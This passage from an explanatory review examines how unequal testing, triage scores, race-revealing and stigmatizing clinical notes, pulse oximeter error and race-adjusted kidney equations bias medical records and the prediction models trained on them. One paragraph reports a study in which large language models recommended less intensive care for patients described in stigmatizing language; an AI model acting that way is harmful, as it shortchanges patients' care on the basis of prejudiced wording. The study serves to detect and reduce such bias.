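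*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared how often Black and White patients were tested at emergency departments in Boston and Ann Arbor, Michigan, starting with 878,134 visits. In Boston, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count, but the White patients had a median age nine years higher and more urgent triage scores.

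The researchers therefore paired each Black patient's visit with a visit by a White patient of the same age and sex, with the same main complaint and triage score. They dropped unmatched visits, which left 235,830. In Boston, the gap in blood count testing shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. The table gives the share of matched Boston patients who had each test, and the difference at both hospitals.

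| Test | White, Boston | Black, Boston | Difference, Boston | Difference, Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

Doctors ordered tests for troponin, a sign of damage to the heart muscle, more often for Black patients. Labels for heart attacks might therefore be more complete for Black patients, while labels for infection might be less so. The study can't show which group received the right amount of testing, because some of the extra tests may have been unnecessary.

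If untested patients were infected as often as tested ones, the lower rate of blood culture testing would hide about 8% of the infections that doctors would otherwise have found in Black patients. A model trained on these records would then predict a risk of about 9.2% when it should predict 10%. The real effect is probably smaller, because doctors tend to test the most likely cases first. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues did not train a model on these records, and they could not have measured the error without knowing which untested patients were ill.

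### When unequal testing changes the ranking

Simulations avoid that problem because the researcher knows who is ill. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) works out when unequal testing makes a model rank one group's patients less accurately. The recorded label is 1 if a patient has the disease and a doctor tests for it, and 0 otherwise, so every untested patient gets a 0. The paper calls a group undertested if its members are less likely to be tested than members of another group at the same risk.

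Undertesting doesn't create a gap in ranking between groups if they have the same distribution of inputs and the same relation between inputs and disease. The inputs then don't distinguish the groups, so in a model without group membership, the missing labels lower everyone's predictions.

If one group is sicker, the result depends on which group is undertested. In the simulations, undertesting the sicker group widened the gap in AUROC, because that group has most of the disease and loses the most labels. Undertesting the healthier group did little harm, with the two groups' AUROCs differing by at most 0.01 even when the labels missed nearly all of its cases. The gap was somewhat larger, at 0.04 to 0.06, on the comparison across groups that Kallus and Zhou proposed.

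The relation between symptoms and disease can also differ between groups, as it does for heart attacks in men and women. A model that is given each patient's group can then rank patients correctly within both groups only if doctors' testing decisions follow the true order of risk within each group. If doctors look for typical male symptoms in women, they will miss some high-risk women and test some low-risk ones, and the model will learn the wrong order from the resulting labels. In the simulations, the gap grew as the groups' symptoms became less alike.

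These results depend on tests being perfectly accurate and inputs fully determining who is ill. They also apply only to how patients are ranked, so predicted risks can still be too low even where there is no gap in AUROC.

One remedy is to train only on tested patients, but this discards data and may not work for patients unlike those doctors test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) proposes a method that keeps the untested patients. It first trains a model on tested patients and estimates each patient's chance of being tested. It then replaces untested patients' zero labels with predicted probabilities and retrains the model, repeating these two steps until the predictions stabilize. Retraining lowers the predictions for untested patients who closely resemble tested ones, but leaves predictions almost unchanged for those who had little chance of being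 tested. This raises predictions for an undertested group relative to the other group.

In one set of simulated data, treating untested patients as healthy gave a median AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.787 for the new method and 0.815 for training only on tested patients. But when the new method and training only on tested patients had similar AUROCs, the new method was usually fairer, with accuracy that differed less between the groups.

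Chang and Wiens also tried the method on 5,301 intensive-care patients, about 90% of whom had had a blood culture. They hid some of the sepsis labels to simulate unequal testing. In the main comparison, the method's AUROC was 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the labels. However, three of the eight alternatives had smaller gaps between Black and White patients. The method assumes that the inputs contain everything needed to predict the disease, which is doubtful when an untested patient is also missing laboratory values.

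### Triage levels and diagnosis codes

In US emergency departments, a nurse usually judges how urgently each patient needs care and assigns a triage score from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Models that predict admission or deterioration often use this score. Peitzman, Carreras Tartak and colleagues (2023), in *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints*, note that Black and Hispanic patients frequently receive less urgent scores than White patients. If those scores understate how ill the patients are, a model that uses them will underestimate the patients' risk.

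Measuring that effect is harder than it was for oxygen, because no test comparable to an arterial sample can show the correct triage level. Researchers can instead compare what happens to patients with the same level. *Fairness in Healthcare Processes* (2026) found differences by age, insurance and language, mostly at the three most urgent levels. In the matched Boston visits, doctors admitted 37.7% of White patients and 35.0% of Black patients with the same triage score, age, sex and complaint.

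The Boston result does not rule out that nurses underestimated Black patients' urgency. Sicker patients should be admitted more often, but admission is also a judgment, and the same bias could affect it. In a model trained to predict admission from triage scores, both the feature and the label might therefore be biased, and adding race as an input could make the model reproduce the doctors' bias. Death within a few days would be a better outcome for testing the triage score.

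*Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025) examines these questions separately at a children's emergency department in Boston. It compares the scores that different groups receive, admission rates at the same score, and the weight a machine-learning model gives each input in each group. Unequal weights would show that the model uses the score differently between groups, but would not show which group's scores are wrong.

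Evidence on diagnosis codes is also indirect. The experiment by Zink and colleagues covered only family history, and under-recording should matter more for common conditions. Suppose 40% of patients have a condition that doubles their risk from 2% to 4%, and diagnosis codes capture half of these patients. The risk among patients without a code is then 2.5%, and the observed risk ratio falls from 2 to 1.6. If only 10% of patients had the condition, the ratio would fall to 1.9.

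The effect also depends on which cases doctors record. If doctors diagnose patients with little access to care only when the disease is advanced, the diagnosis code could predict worse outcomes for them than for other patients. A model might then need to give the code more weight in the group with poorer records, the reverse of what Zink and colleagues found for family history.

### Notes that reveal a patient's race

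Clinical notes can fill some of the gaps left by codes, but they contain information about race even after developers delete every mention of it. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) removed words such as "Black" and "Caucasian" from nursing notes on 57,839 patients at hospitals in Boston and New York, then trained models to tell Black patients from White ones. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York, compared with 0.74 for vital signs in Velichkovska and colleagues' study.

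Some of the clues to a patient's race were medical, such as sickle cell disease and asthma in notes on Black patients. Others came from what nurses could see or chose to mention. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" pointed to White patients, perhaps because nurses miss these signs on darker skin. If so, a model that predicts skin injuries from notes would more often lack this information for Black patients. Among married women in Boston, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients.

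Deleting the 25 words most predictive of each race lowered the Boston AUROC only to 0.73, so the information about race is spread widely through the text.

Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the patient's race from ten of the notes. The researchers chose four notes that the model had classified correctly, four that it had got wrong and two on which it was unsure. The physicians were right 54% of the time, which the researchers take as evidence that doctors can't detect the information the model uses. But the model would score only about 50% on those ten notes, so the test shows that physicians find the task difficult without showing that the model is better at it.

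Adam and colleagues simulated how this hidden information could affect a later model. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients, randomly assigned half of them an imaginary condition, and made treatment for it less likely for Black patients. They then trained a model to recommend treatment from the condition and the redacted notes. The racial gap in the model's recommendations was about a third as large as the gap in treatment rates. It was about 3 percentage points when treatment rates differed by 10 points, and nearly 10 points when they differed by 30.

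The bias in this simulation was in the label, and the notes only helped the model reproduce it.

### Stigmatizing language

Notes also contain opinions about patients. Clinicians may write that a patient "claims" to be in pain or is "noncompliant". Researchers call such wording stigmatizing language. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* found it more often in notes on Black patients than on White patients, but Black patients were also more likely to have notes with language that respected their preferences.

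In *Echoes of Biases*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether stigmatizing words harm a model that predicts death in intensive care. They used 566,597 notes from the Boston hospital and a published list of such words. At least one of the words appeared in 24.2% of notes on Black patients and 22.4% of notes on White patients. They trained the same kind of neural network on the notes with and without these words. They also tried removing only the words written by clinicians who shared patients with many colleagues.

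The table shows F1 scores for models that used notes from the first 24 hours. These scores average the results for patients who died and patients who survived.

| Words removed | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 64.1% |
| All listed words | 63.7% | 63.8% |
| Only those by well-connected clinicians | 68.7% | 64.0% |

Removing all the words almost closed the racial gap, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that the language caused it. That is hard to accept because removing fewer words raised the score for Black patients by another 5 points (last row), more than the entire original gap. Results that vary this much may depend largely on chance differences between training runs, and the main comparisons have no confidence intervals.

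Removing the words from notes covering the whole stay raised accuracy from 81.6% to 86.4%, but the published figures imply that it lowered recall for deaths from 46% to about 34%. Some of the listed words carry medical information. In one of the study's examples, a patient who had fallen down steps and lost consciousness was "combative" on waking, which can be a sign of a head injury.

Another of their experiments is easier to interpret because it changes only one sentence. Adding a statement that the patient was African American to every test note lowered recall for deaths from 46.3% to 40.6%, while "Caucasian" lowered it only to 46.0%. A statement about past drug abuse lowered it to 42.7%, and drug abuse together with African American race lowered it to 36.6%. The two effects roughly add up, so there is little sign that mentioning drug abuse lowered recall more when the patient was described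 as African American.

Large language models also respond to stigmatizing wording. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral descriptions of invented patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, then replaced up to 21 phrases with stigmatizing ones. All nine models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tended to recommend less intensive care when the wording was stigmatizing. One stigmatizing sentence shifted the recommendations, and more sentences shifted them further. Changing the patient's race, age or gender had much less effect than changing the wording.

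Part of the shift may come from differences in the facts given. In one neutral description, the patient has eight to ten pain crises a year and usually needs opioids for them. The stigmatizing version describes the patient as narcotic dependent and often in the emergency department, but omits the reason for the visits. The scoring also gave the most points to the most intensive option, such as the highest dose of a strong opioid, which is not always the best care.

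Huang and colleagues tried two fixes on the model with the largest bias for each disease. Letting the model reason at length before answering reduced but did not eliminate the bias. Asking the model to first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well.

Software now drafts many clinical notes from recordings of appointments, which could change how often stigmatizing language reaches a model. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,297 sections of AI-drafted notes with the versions that clinicians signed at a California health system. Stigmatizing terms appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. Clinicians removed at least one term from 23% of the drafts that had any, and added at least one to 8% of the drafts that had none.

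These counts probably overstate the problem, because the most common term was "control", which doctors also use in phrases like "blood pressure control". But the words that clinicians added most often were "states" and "apparently", which can cast doubt on what a patient says. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, language expressing doubt also reduced the intensity of care the most.

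## Whether oximeter error changes the care patients receive

A falsely high oxygen reading can affect a patient's record twice, first as a number and then through the care decisions based on it. A patient whose oximeter reads 95% may get no oxygen, no drug treatment and no hospital bed, and later models use those decisions as data. The amount of oxygen a patient breathes is an input to the respiratory part of SOFA, and transfer to intensive care or a ventilator is a common label. Crooks, West and colleagues (2024), in *A requirement for the use of supplementary oxygen*, warn that using supplementary oxygen as a criterion for other treatments may introduce bias against non-white patients. If a patient doesn't get oxygen because of a falsely high reading, they don't qualify for those treatments either.

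Some labels come almost directly from the oximeter. Sleep laboratories often count a pause in breathing only if the oxygen reading also falls by a set amount. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that, of the breathing events visible in the airflow, this kind of scoring picked up about 20% fewer in Black participants than in White participants. At that rate, a Black patient who should score 17 events an hour would score about 14, which is below the 15 at which doctors usually call sleep apnea moderate.

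For oximeter error to explain this, the error would have to grow as saturation drops, because a constant offset cancels out when the laboratory measures a fall. If the oximeter reads 1 point high at a true saturation of 96% and 2 points high at 91%, a fall of 5 points appears as 4. Real differences in how far participants' oxygen fell could also contribute.

Clinicians can correct a faulty oximeter reading or make its effects worse. For example, a nurse who notices fast breathing may ask for a blood test even though the reading looks normal. The difference in care between Black and White patients depends on how clinicians make decisions, and on whether the patients being compared have the same reading or the same true saturation.

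| How clinicians decide | Black patients' care at the same reading | Black patients' care at the same arterial saturation |
|---|---|---|
| By the reading alone | The same | Less |
| By the reading and other signs of illness | More | Less, but by a smaller amount |
| By the reading, but responding less to Black patients | Less | Less, by a larger amount |

### Less follow-up at the same reading

The largest study, *Clinician behavior when skin tone affects test results* (Alsan, Einav and colleagues, 2026), used records of 3.5 million visits to Veterans Affairs emergency departments between 2014 and 2018. Staff there clip an oximeter to every patient on arrival. Black patients received less follow-up care than White patients with the same reading. According to Stanford's *Pulse oximeter bias linked to gaps in care for Black patients*, the visits came from 105 facilities, and Black patients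 received supplemental oxygen less often.

The oximeter's error alone can't produce this pattern, which is the bottom row of the table. Suppose that among patients with a reading of 93%, 10% of White patients and 14% of Black patients need oxygen. Doctors who relied only on the reading might give oxygen to 10% of each group, which is 4 percentage points too few for Black patients. Doctors who also noticed other signs of illness would give it to more than 10% of Black patients. If doctors give it to only 8% of Black patients, the shortfall is 6 points, and the oximeter's error accounts for only 4 of them.

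The rest need not come from doctors' attitudes to race, because patients with the same reading can differ in age, other illnesses and why they sought care. Chronic lung disease, for instance, gives doctors a reason to test and treat. In the Boston emergency department described in the previous section, most of the racial gap in blood count testing disappeared when researchers compared similar patients. Any estimate of how much of the Veterans Affairs gap reflects unequal treatment of similar patients therefore depends on which differences researchers account for.

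Alsan and colleagues softened their conclusion before publication. In the August 2025 abstract of their working paper, they wrote that the oximeter's bias "is propagated and amplified" in later care, but in the published version they wrote that it "can be propagated and potentially amplified".

For a prediction model, a gap in this direction is worse than no gap. A model can compensate for an oximeter offset if its inputs include each patient's group and it trains on an accurate label. With death as the label, the model would learn to add risk for Black patients at a given reading. With "received oxygen" as the label, a model trained on these visits would learn to lower its estimate for Black patients instead, and would recommend oxygen less often for the patients who are more likely to need it. Leaving race out would remove that explicit adjustment, but the model would still treat patients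 with the same reading as equally in need of oxygen.

### Oxygen flow in intensive care

Gottlieb, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion about clinicians in *Assessment of racial and ethnic differences in oxygen supplementation*. They studied 3,069 intensive care patients at one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, of whom 2,667 were White, 207 Black, 112 Hispanic and 83 Asian. The outcome was the time-weighted average flow of supplemental oxygen.

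2 Minute Medicine's *Racial and ethnic discrepancies in pulse oximetry performance* reports each result relative to White patients. Readings are compared at the same blood saturation, and flow figures are adjusted for other patient characteristics.

| Group | Oximeter reading, percentage points | Oxygen flow, liters per minute (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.92 higher | 0.29 lower (0.13 to 0.46) |
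| Hispanic | 0.62 higher | 0.24 lower (0.02 to 0.46) |
| Asian | 0.60 higher | 0.29 lower (0.04 to 0.55) |

The researchers then adjusted for the gap between each patient's average SpO2 and average blood saturation. After this adjustment, race and ethnicity were no longer associated with oxygen flow, Ganga reported for the medical site Consultant360. The news service MDedge took this to mean that physicians were responding consistently to the readings, with no direct racial bias. If so, this case belongs in the top row of the first table.

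The sample is too small to rule out a direct effect. The estimate for Black patients has a margin of error of about 0.17 liters per minute, so the study could easily have missed an effect of 0.1. The SpO2 and arterial blood readings were also not matched in time. Staff record SpO2 around the clock but draw arterial blood mostly when they are worried, so the gap between a patient's two averages reflects when staff chose to test as well as the oximeter's error. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Racial Disparities in Care Tied to Differences in Pulse Oximeter Performance* (2022) lists other limits, including that every patient got oxygen through a nasal cannula (a thin tube under the nose) and that nobody measured skin tone.

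A difference of 0.3 liters of oxygen per minute is small for a patient, but it can change a score. By a common bedside rule, the fraction of oxygen in the air a patient breathes (FiO2) is 20% plus about 4 percentage points for each liter per minute. Suppose a nurse turns up the flow until the oximeter shows 94%. A White patient might need 3 liters per minute, which makes FiO2 0.32 and the ratio SpO2/FiO2 294. SOFA-2 gives 1 point for that ratio. An equally ill Black patient whose oximeter reads too high might reach 94% at 2.7 liters per minute, which makes the ratio 305 and gives 0 points. Both patients have the same SpO2 in their records, so the error shows up only in how much oxygen they were given.

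### Isolating the path through the oxygen measurements

Race can be associated with treatment through many factors, such as kidney disease, age or the hospital a patient goes to. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the part of this association that involves oxygen measurements. They studied invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube in the windpipe.

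Their measure compares two averages. One is the outcome if every patient were Black. The other is the outcome if every patient were Black in all respects except that the oxygen values were those of a White patient with the same other measurements. The difference between the two is the effect through oxygen alone, which they call the V-specific direct effect:

VDE = E[Y(x₁)] − E[Y(x₁, V(x₀, W(x₁)))].

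Here x₁ stands for Black and x₀ for White. Y is the outcome, V is the oxygen values, and W is the other measurements after admission, such as lactate, creatinine and breathing rate. The inner term V(x₀, W(x₁)) is the oxygen values a patient would have if they were White but W stayed as it would be if they were Black.

Nobody can observe such a patient, so the second average has to come from combining records of real ones. With Z for age, sex and illness before admission, it equals the sum over all values of w, v and z of

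E[Y | x₁, w, v, z] × P(v | x₀, w, z) × P(w | x₁, z) × P(z).

The formula, read from right to left, starts with a patient's background, followed by the other measurements that Black patients with that background have, and then the oxygen values of White patients with the same background and measurements. It ends with how clinicians treated Black patients who had all of those values.

Suppose that, among patients with the same background and laboratory results, the oximeter gives a low reading for 20% of White patients and 15% of Black patients. Clinicians ventilate 40% of Black patients with a low reading and 10% of other Black patients. On average, they ventilate 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 10%, or 14.5%, of Black patients. If Black patients had low readings as often as White patients, the average would be 0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 10%, or 16%. The effect through oxygen is therefore −1.5 percentage points,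 meaning that Black patients are ventilated less often because of the difference in readings.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 37,222 intensive-care admissions in eICU, which covers hospitals across the US, and 4,897 in MIMIC-IV, which comes from the Boston hospital that Gottlieb and colleagues studied.

| Effect through oxygen measurements, Black compared with White | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
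|---|---|---|
| Share of patients ventilated, percentage points | −0.21 (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Length of first ventilation, hours | +2.3 (2.2 to 2.5) | +7.4 (6.9 to 7.9) |

Oximeter error therefore changes the share of patients who get a ventilator by about two to five in a thousand. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clinicians may draw on other information in this decision. The effect on duration is larger but harder to interpret. An overly high reading should shorten treatment by making clinicians more willing to take a patient off the ventilator. But it might also delay ventilation until patients are sicker and need longer to recover.

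Results within narrower ranges do not establish why ventilation lasted longer for Black patients. In both databases, the difference appeared when SpO2 was 90% to 95% and at least 10 points too high, as expected from hidden hypoxemia. But it also appeared when SpO2 was 80% to 90% and at least 10 points too low, which overestimation can't explain. Some of these groups contain only a few dozen admissions.

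The intervals in the table look too narrow. The interval for ventilation duration in MIMIC-IV spans one hour, although the sample has fewer than 5,000 admissions and ventilation often lasts days. Zhang and colleagues averaged their estimates over 500 resampled versions of the data, and the intervals may describe the precision of that average. If so, the usual intervals, which describe the spread among the 500 estimates, would be about 22 times as wide, and all four would include zero.

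### What the causal estimate assumes

The estimate is valid only if the researchers' causal diagram is correct. Age, sex and the two scores for earlier illness must account for all confounding between race and the other variables, including the outcome. The data must include both Black and White patients with similar records, so that they can be compared. No unrecorded factor may influence both the oxygen values and the other measurements, and Zhang and colleagues state that the effect cannot be identified if one does.

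In intensive care, the listed background variables very probably omit some confounders. Severe pneumonia speeds up breathing and lowers oxygen saturation, but a patient's age and chronic illnesses do not show how severe the pneumonia is. The variables also omit the hospital. If Black patients in eICU more often went to hospitals with different oximeters and ventilation practices, the method could count that as an effect of oxygen measurement.

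Another problem is that V includes the SpO2 reading, the arterial saturation and the difference between them, so the figures in the table measure the combined influence of all three, not just of device error. If Black patients really had lower arterial saturation than White patients with similar laboratory results, and clinicians ventilated them longer for that reason, the effect would appear in the table even with perfect oximeters.

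The statistical method is sounder than these assumptions. The estimator combines a model of the outcome with a set of weights, and its bias depends on the product of their errors, so if each is off by a tenth, the combined error is closer to a hundredth. In simulated data where the true answer was known, its estimates approached that answer as the sample grew. But the simulations assumed the diagram was correct, so they could not test whether it was.

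Zhang and colleagues' criticism of earlier work is still reasonable. They repeated their analysis in the style of Gottlieb and colleagues, without the other measurements taken after admission. Leaving these out could exaggerate the estimated effect through oxygen and even reverse its direction. Part of what Gottlieb and colleagues attributed to the oximeter may therefore have come from other differences in the patients' condition.

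### Delays in treating covid-19

During the pandemic, hospitals gave certain drugs according to fixed oxygen thresholds, so an error of one point could decide whether a patient qualified. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximeter Device Inaccuracy and Estimated Clinical Impact* (2023) examined records from Sutter Health, a hospital system in northern California. In 43,753 adults with paired readings, oximeters overestimated oxygen by 1 point more in Black patients than in White patients. The researchers then turned to 8,735 adults who came to emergency departments with covid-19, and linked the error to:

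- a 3.1-point lower chance of admission
- a 3.1-point lower chance of treatment with the steroid dexamethasone, and a delay of 37 minutes in starting it
- a 4.5-point lower chance of supplemental oxygen, and a delay of more than four and a half hours

The estimate of the error comes from the first group and the treatment data come from the second, so the result assumes that the error was the same in both. The oxygen delay is surprisingly long for an average error of one point.

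Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry*, observed the misreadings directly in records from 186 hospitals of HCA Healthcare, a US hospital company. Patients there qualified for dexamethasone or the antiviral remdesivir at a saturation below 94%. A patient had an *unrecognized need* if the first arterial sample was below 94% but the oximeter showed 94% or more. Among 8,635 patients who had seemed well enough on admission, the odds of an unrecognized need were 46% higher for Black patients and 18% higher for Hispanic patients than for White patients.

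Patients with an unrecognized need waited a median of 7.3 hours for treatment, compared with 6.5 hours for those whose need the oximeter detected. The difference of about 48 minutes is close to Sutter Health's 37-minute delay for dexamethasone. However, the Sutter figure is an average that should include many Black patients whose oximeter readings did not mislead clinicians. If only patients with misleading readings wait longer, the average delay across all Black patients should be much shorter than 48 minutes. The Sutter estimate may therefore include other causes of delay.

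Fawzy and colleagues found no significant sign that a misreading did more harm to one racial group than another (P = 0.45). If the harm is equal, Black patients lose more time only because oximeters mislead clinicians about them more often. The median waits cast some doubt on this explanation, because Black patients waited 9.5 hours when their need was unrecognized and 7.4 hours when it was recognized, compared with 7.1 and 7.2 hours for White patients. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, judges the evidence on clinical impact insufficient for firm conclusions, but finds hints that Black patients with undetected hypoxemia get poorer treatment than White patients with undetected hypoxemia.

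The evidence on health outcomes is mixed. Patients whose need for treatment went unrecognized had 2.4 times the odds of readmission within 30 days compared with patients whose need was recognized, but the published percentages imply that this estimate is based on only about 75 readmissions. Their odds of death were 16% lower, with a confidence interval that just included no difference.

An English study suggests that clinicians do not fully correct for oximeter error even when patients show another sign of illness. *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer* reports that, at transfer to intensive care, Black and mixed-race covid-19 patients were taking 3.9 more breaths a minute than White patients, and Indian and Pakistani patients 3.1 more. Both groups had the same oximeter readings as White patients but lower arterial saturations. They would probably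 have been transferred earlier if doctors had given their fast breathing enough weight to make up for the misleading readings. Late arrival at the hospital could also produce some of this pattern.

### Who gets a blood gas test

Most of these studies can include a patient only if a doctor ordered an arterial blood gas test, and most patients don't get one. Matos, Alwakeel and colleagues (2025), in *Differences in Arterial Blood Gas Testing by Race and Sex*, examined 184,178 intensive-care admissions at 161 US hospitals between 2001 and 2019. Only 35% included a test. The odds of being tested were 14% lower for Black patients, 19% lower for Asian patients and 8% lower for Hispanic patients than for White patients. Black patients also waited longer for the first test and had fewer repeat tests.

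Those figures are adjusted for age, hospital and SOFA score, and the SOFA adjustment may distort them. As the section on severity scores explained, a Black patient can have a higher SOFA score than an equally ill White patient because of creatinine. Black patients may therefore be somewhat less ill than White patients with the same score, which would give doctors reason to test fewer of them.

Unequal testing can hide a real difference between groups. Suppose 1,000 patients in each of two groups have normal-looking readings, but 100 in group A and 150 in group B have hidden hypoxemia. Doctors test half of the affected patients in group A and 30% of those in group B, along with 10% of everyone else. They find hidden hypoxemia in 50 of the 140 patients tested in group A and 45 of the 130 tested in group B. The rate among tested patients is about 35% in both groups, although the true rates are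 10% in group A and 15% in group B.

The gap in care disappears from the sample too. If doctors give oxygen to everyone whose test shows a shortage, every patient in the sample who needs oxygen gets it. But across all 2,000 patients, half of those who need oxygen in group A receive it, compared with 30% in group B. Fawzy and colleagues recognize this problem in their own data, where only 54% of otherwise eligible patients had a matched pair of readings. They expect that untested patients would have done worse.

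Selective testing can also exaggerate a difference between groups. If doctors test half of the affected patients in both groups but only 5% of the unaffected ones in group B, hidden hypoxemia appears in 64% of group B's tested patients and 36% of group A's. The direction of the bias depends on which patients doctors do not test, which the records do not show. The twin-model experiment on oximeter error has the same limitation because it also used only patients with arterial samples.

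Testing patterns also differ between settings. A Sutter Health emergency doctor told MedTech Dive that many more Black patients there got the confirmatory blood test, the opposite of what Matos and colleagues found. In Fawzy and colleagues' covid-19 data, Black patients had their first arterial sample sooner than White patients, after a median of 6.2 hours rather than 7.4. Doctors treating covid-19 may have known about the oximeter problem, or the Black patients may have had other conditions that called for the test.

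Alsan and colleagues avoid selecting patients by blood gas testing because every emergency patient has an oximeter reading, but they do not know most patients' true saturation. They therefore rely on other studies for the size of the oximeter's error when they argue that Black patients need more care at the same reading. Hospital studies of that error include only patients who had blood gas tests, but laboratory studies, in which every volunteer gives arterial blood, find an error in the same direction.

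### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different decisions in different patients.

| Study | Setting | Blood gas test required | Result for Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alsan and colleagues | Emergency departments | No | Less follow-up at the same reading |
| Gottlieb and colleagues | One hospital's intensive care | Yes | Less oxygen, with no separate effect of race |
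| Zhang and colleagues | Intensive care, two databases | Yes | Almost no effect on starting ventilation, longer duration |
| Sutter Health study | Emergency departments, covid-19 | Only to measure the error | Fewer and later treatments |
| Fawzy and colleagues | Hospital inpatients, covid-19 | Yes | More unrecognized need, similar delay once misread |

Treatment decisions differ in how closely they follow the oximeter. Nurses adjust oxygen flow based on the reading, and the covid-19 rules set a cut-off on it, so an error of a point or two can affect treatment almost directly. Before putting a patient on a ventilator, doctors also consider the patient's effort to breathe, alertness and blood gas results. The findings of Gottlieb and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues can therefore both be right, even though they come from the same Boston hospital.

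The conflict between Gottlieb and colleagues and Alsan and colleagues is harder to resolve. Gottlieb and colleagues found equal treatment at equal readings, and Alsan and colleagues did not. Intensive-care staff watch each patient continuously, and everyone in Gottlieb and colleagues' sample had already had an arterial sample taken. In an emergency department, someone must first decide that a patient with a reading of 94% needs further assessment. A study that starts with tested patients would miss unequal treatment at that earlier stage. A small gap is also easier to detect in the Veterans Affairs data, which cover 3.5 million visits, than in the Boston data, which include 207 Black patients.

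These differences affect which labels a developer can trust. Oximeter error seems to have little influence on the decision to put a patient on a ventilator, which supplies the label for models that predict ventilation. But staff decide on supplemental oxygen and admission from the emergency department soon after the reading, often before anyone has drawn arterial blood. If the oximeter misled them, a label based on either decision repeats the error in the model's input, and the model will look accurate when developers test it on the same records.

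## Replacing equations that adjust for race

When a laboratory changes the equation behind a test result, the same blood sample produces a different number. Since 2021, many US hospitals and laboratories have removed race from the standard equations for kidney and lung function. Most studies of this change recalculate existing results and count the patients who would cross a threshold. For kidney transplants, researchers have also followed what happened to patients afterwards.

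### One blood test, different kidney estimates

Doctors describe kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly requires infusing a chemical and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine. The most widely used equation from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives the 2021 replacement, which has no race term. For a woman with creatinine above 0.7 mg/dL, the two equations are:

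2009: 141 × (creatinine/0.7)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 (× 1.159 if Black)

2021: 142 × (creatinine/0.7)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012

The table compares two 58-year-old women at three creatinine levels. One is the woman from the first section, whose record we now assume lists her as Black, and the other is White.

| Creatinine, mg/dL | Black woman, 2009 | White woman, 2009 | Either woman, 2021 | Nearby threshold |
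|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 64.1 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 60, moderate kidney disease |
| 2.0 | 31.1 | 26.8 | 28.4 | 30, limit for the diabetes drug metformin |
| 2.7 | 21.6 | 18.7 | 19.8 | 20, start of transplant waiting time |

In each row, the Black woman crosses a threshold she did not cross before. Her estimate falls by 8% to 9%, and the White woman's rises by 5% to 6%, because the developers refitted the whole equation instead of just deleting the race term.

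Neither equation is accurate for everyone. In the developers' own tests, the 2009 equation overestimated measured GFR by a median of 3.7 points in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The 2021 equation underestimated it by about as much in Black participants, 3.6 points, and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. The gap between the groups' errors grew from about 3 points to more than 7. If the race term had been deleted from the 2009 equation without refitting, the equation would have underestimated GFR in Black participants by 7.1 points.

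### Disease stages and drug doses

*Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications* (Walther, Winkelmayer and Navaneethan, 2022) applied both equations to a national health survey and estimated that 5.5 million US adults would change stage. About 1.0 million, all Black, would move to a more severe stage, and 4.5 million, none of them Black, would move to a less severe one. The share of Black adults with an estimate below 60 rose from 7.1% to 9.9%, while the share of other adults fell from 7.5% to 5.9%.

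An earlier diagnosis can bring treatment sooner, so some of the 4.5 million may be worse off after the change. Most people who switched stage were close to the cut-off of 60, and they had similar rates of health problems whichever way they moved. For example, anemia affected 6.6% of those who moved below 60 and 6.2% of those who moved above it, compared with 15.6% of people whom both equations placed in the 45 to 59 range. These figures are consistent with mild disease on both sides of the cut-off and can't show which equation is right.

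A lower GFR estimate can make Black patients lose access to some drugs. US labeling advises against metformin when estimated GFR is below 30, so the Black woman with a creatinine of 2.0 would have to stop taking it. If her true GFR is 33, she loses a useful drug unnecessarily, but if it is 27, the old equation was putting her at risk. Manjula Kurella Tamura, who worked on a study of veterans' kidney estimates, warned in Medical Xpress (2021) that simply dropping race adjustment could reduce the use of first-line treatments for diabetes and diabetic kidney disease. Some drug doses don't change, because they are based on the older Cockcroft-Gault formula, which uses body weight and has never included race. The SOFA score doesn't change either, because it uses creatinine directly.

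### Predicted risk of kidney failure

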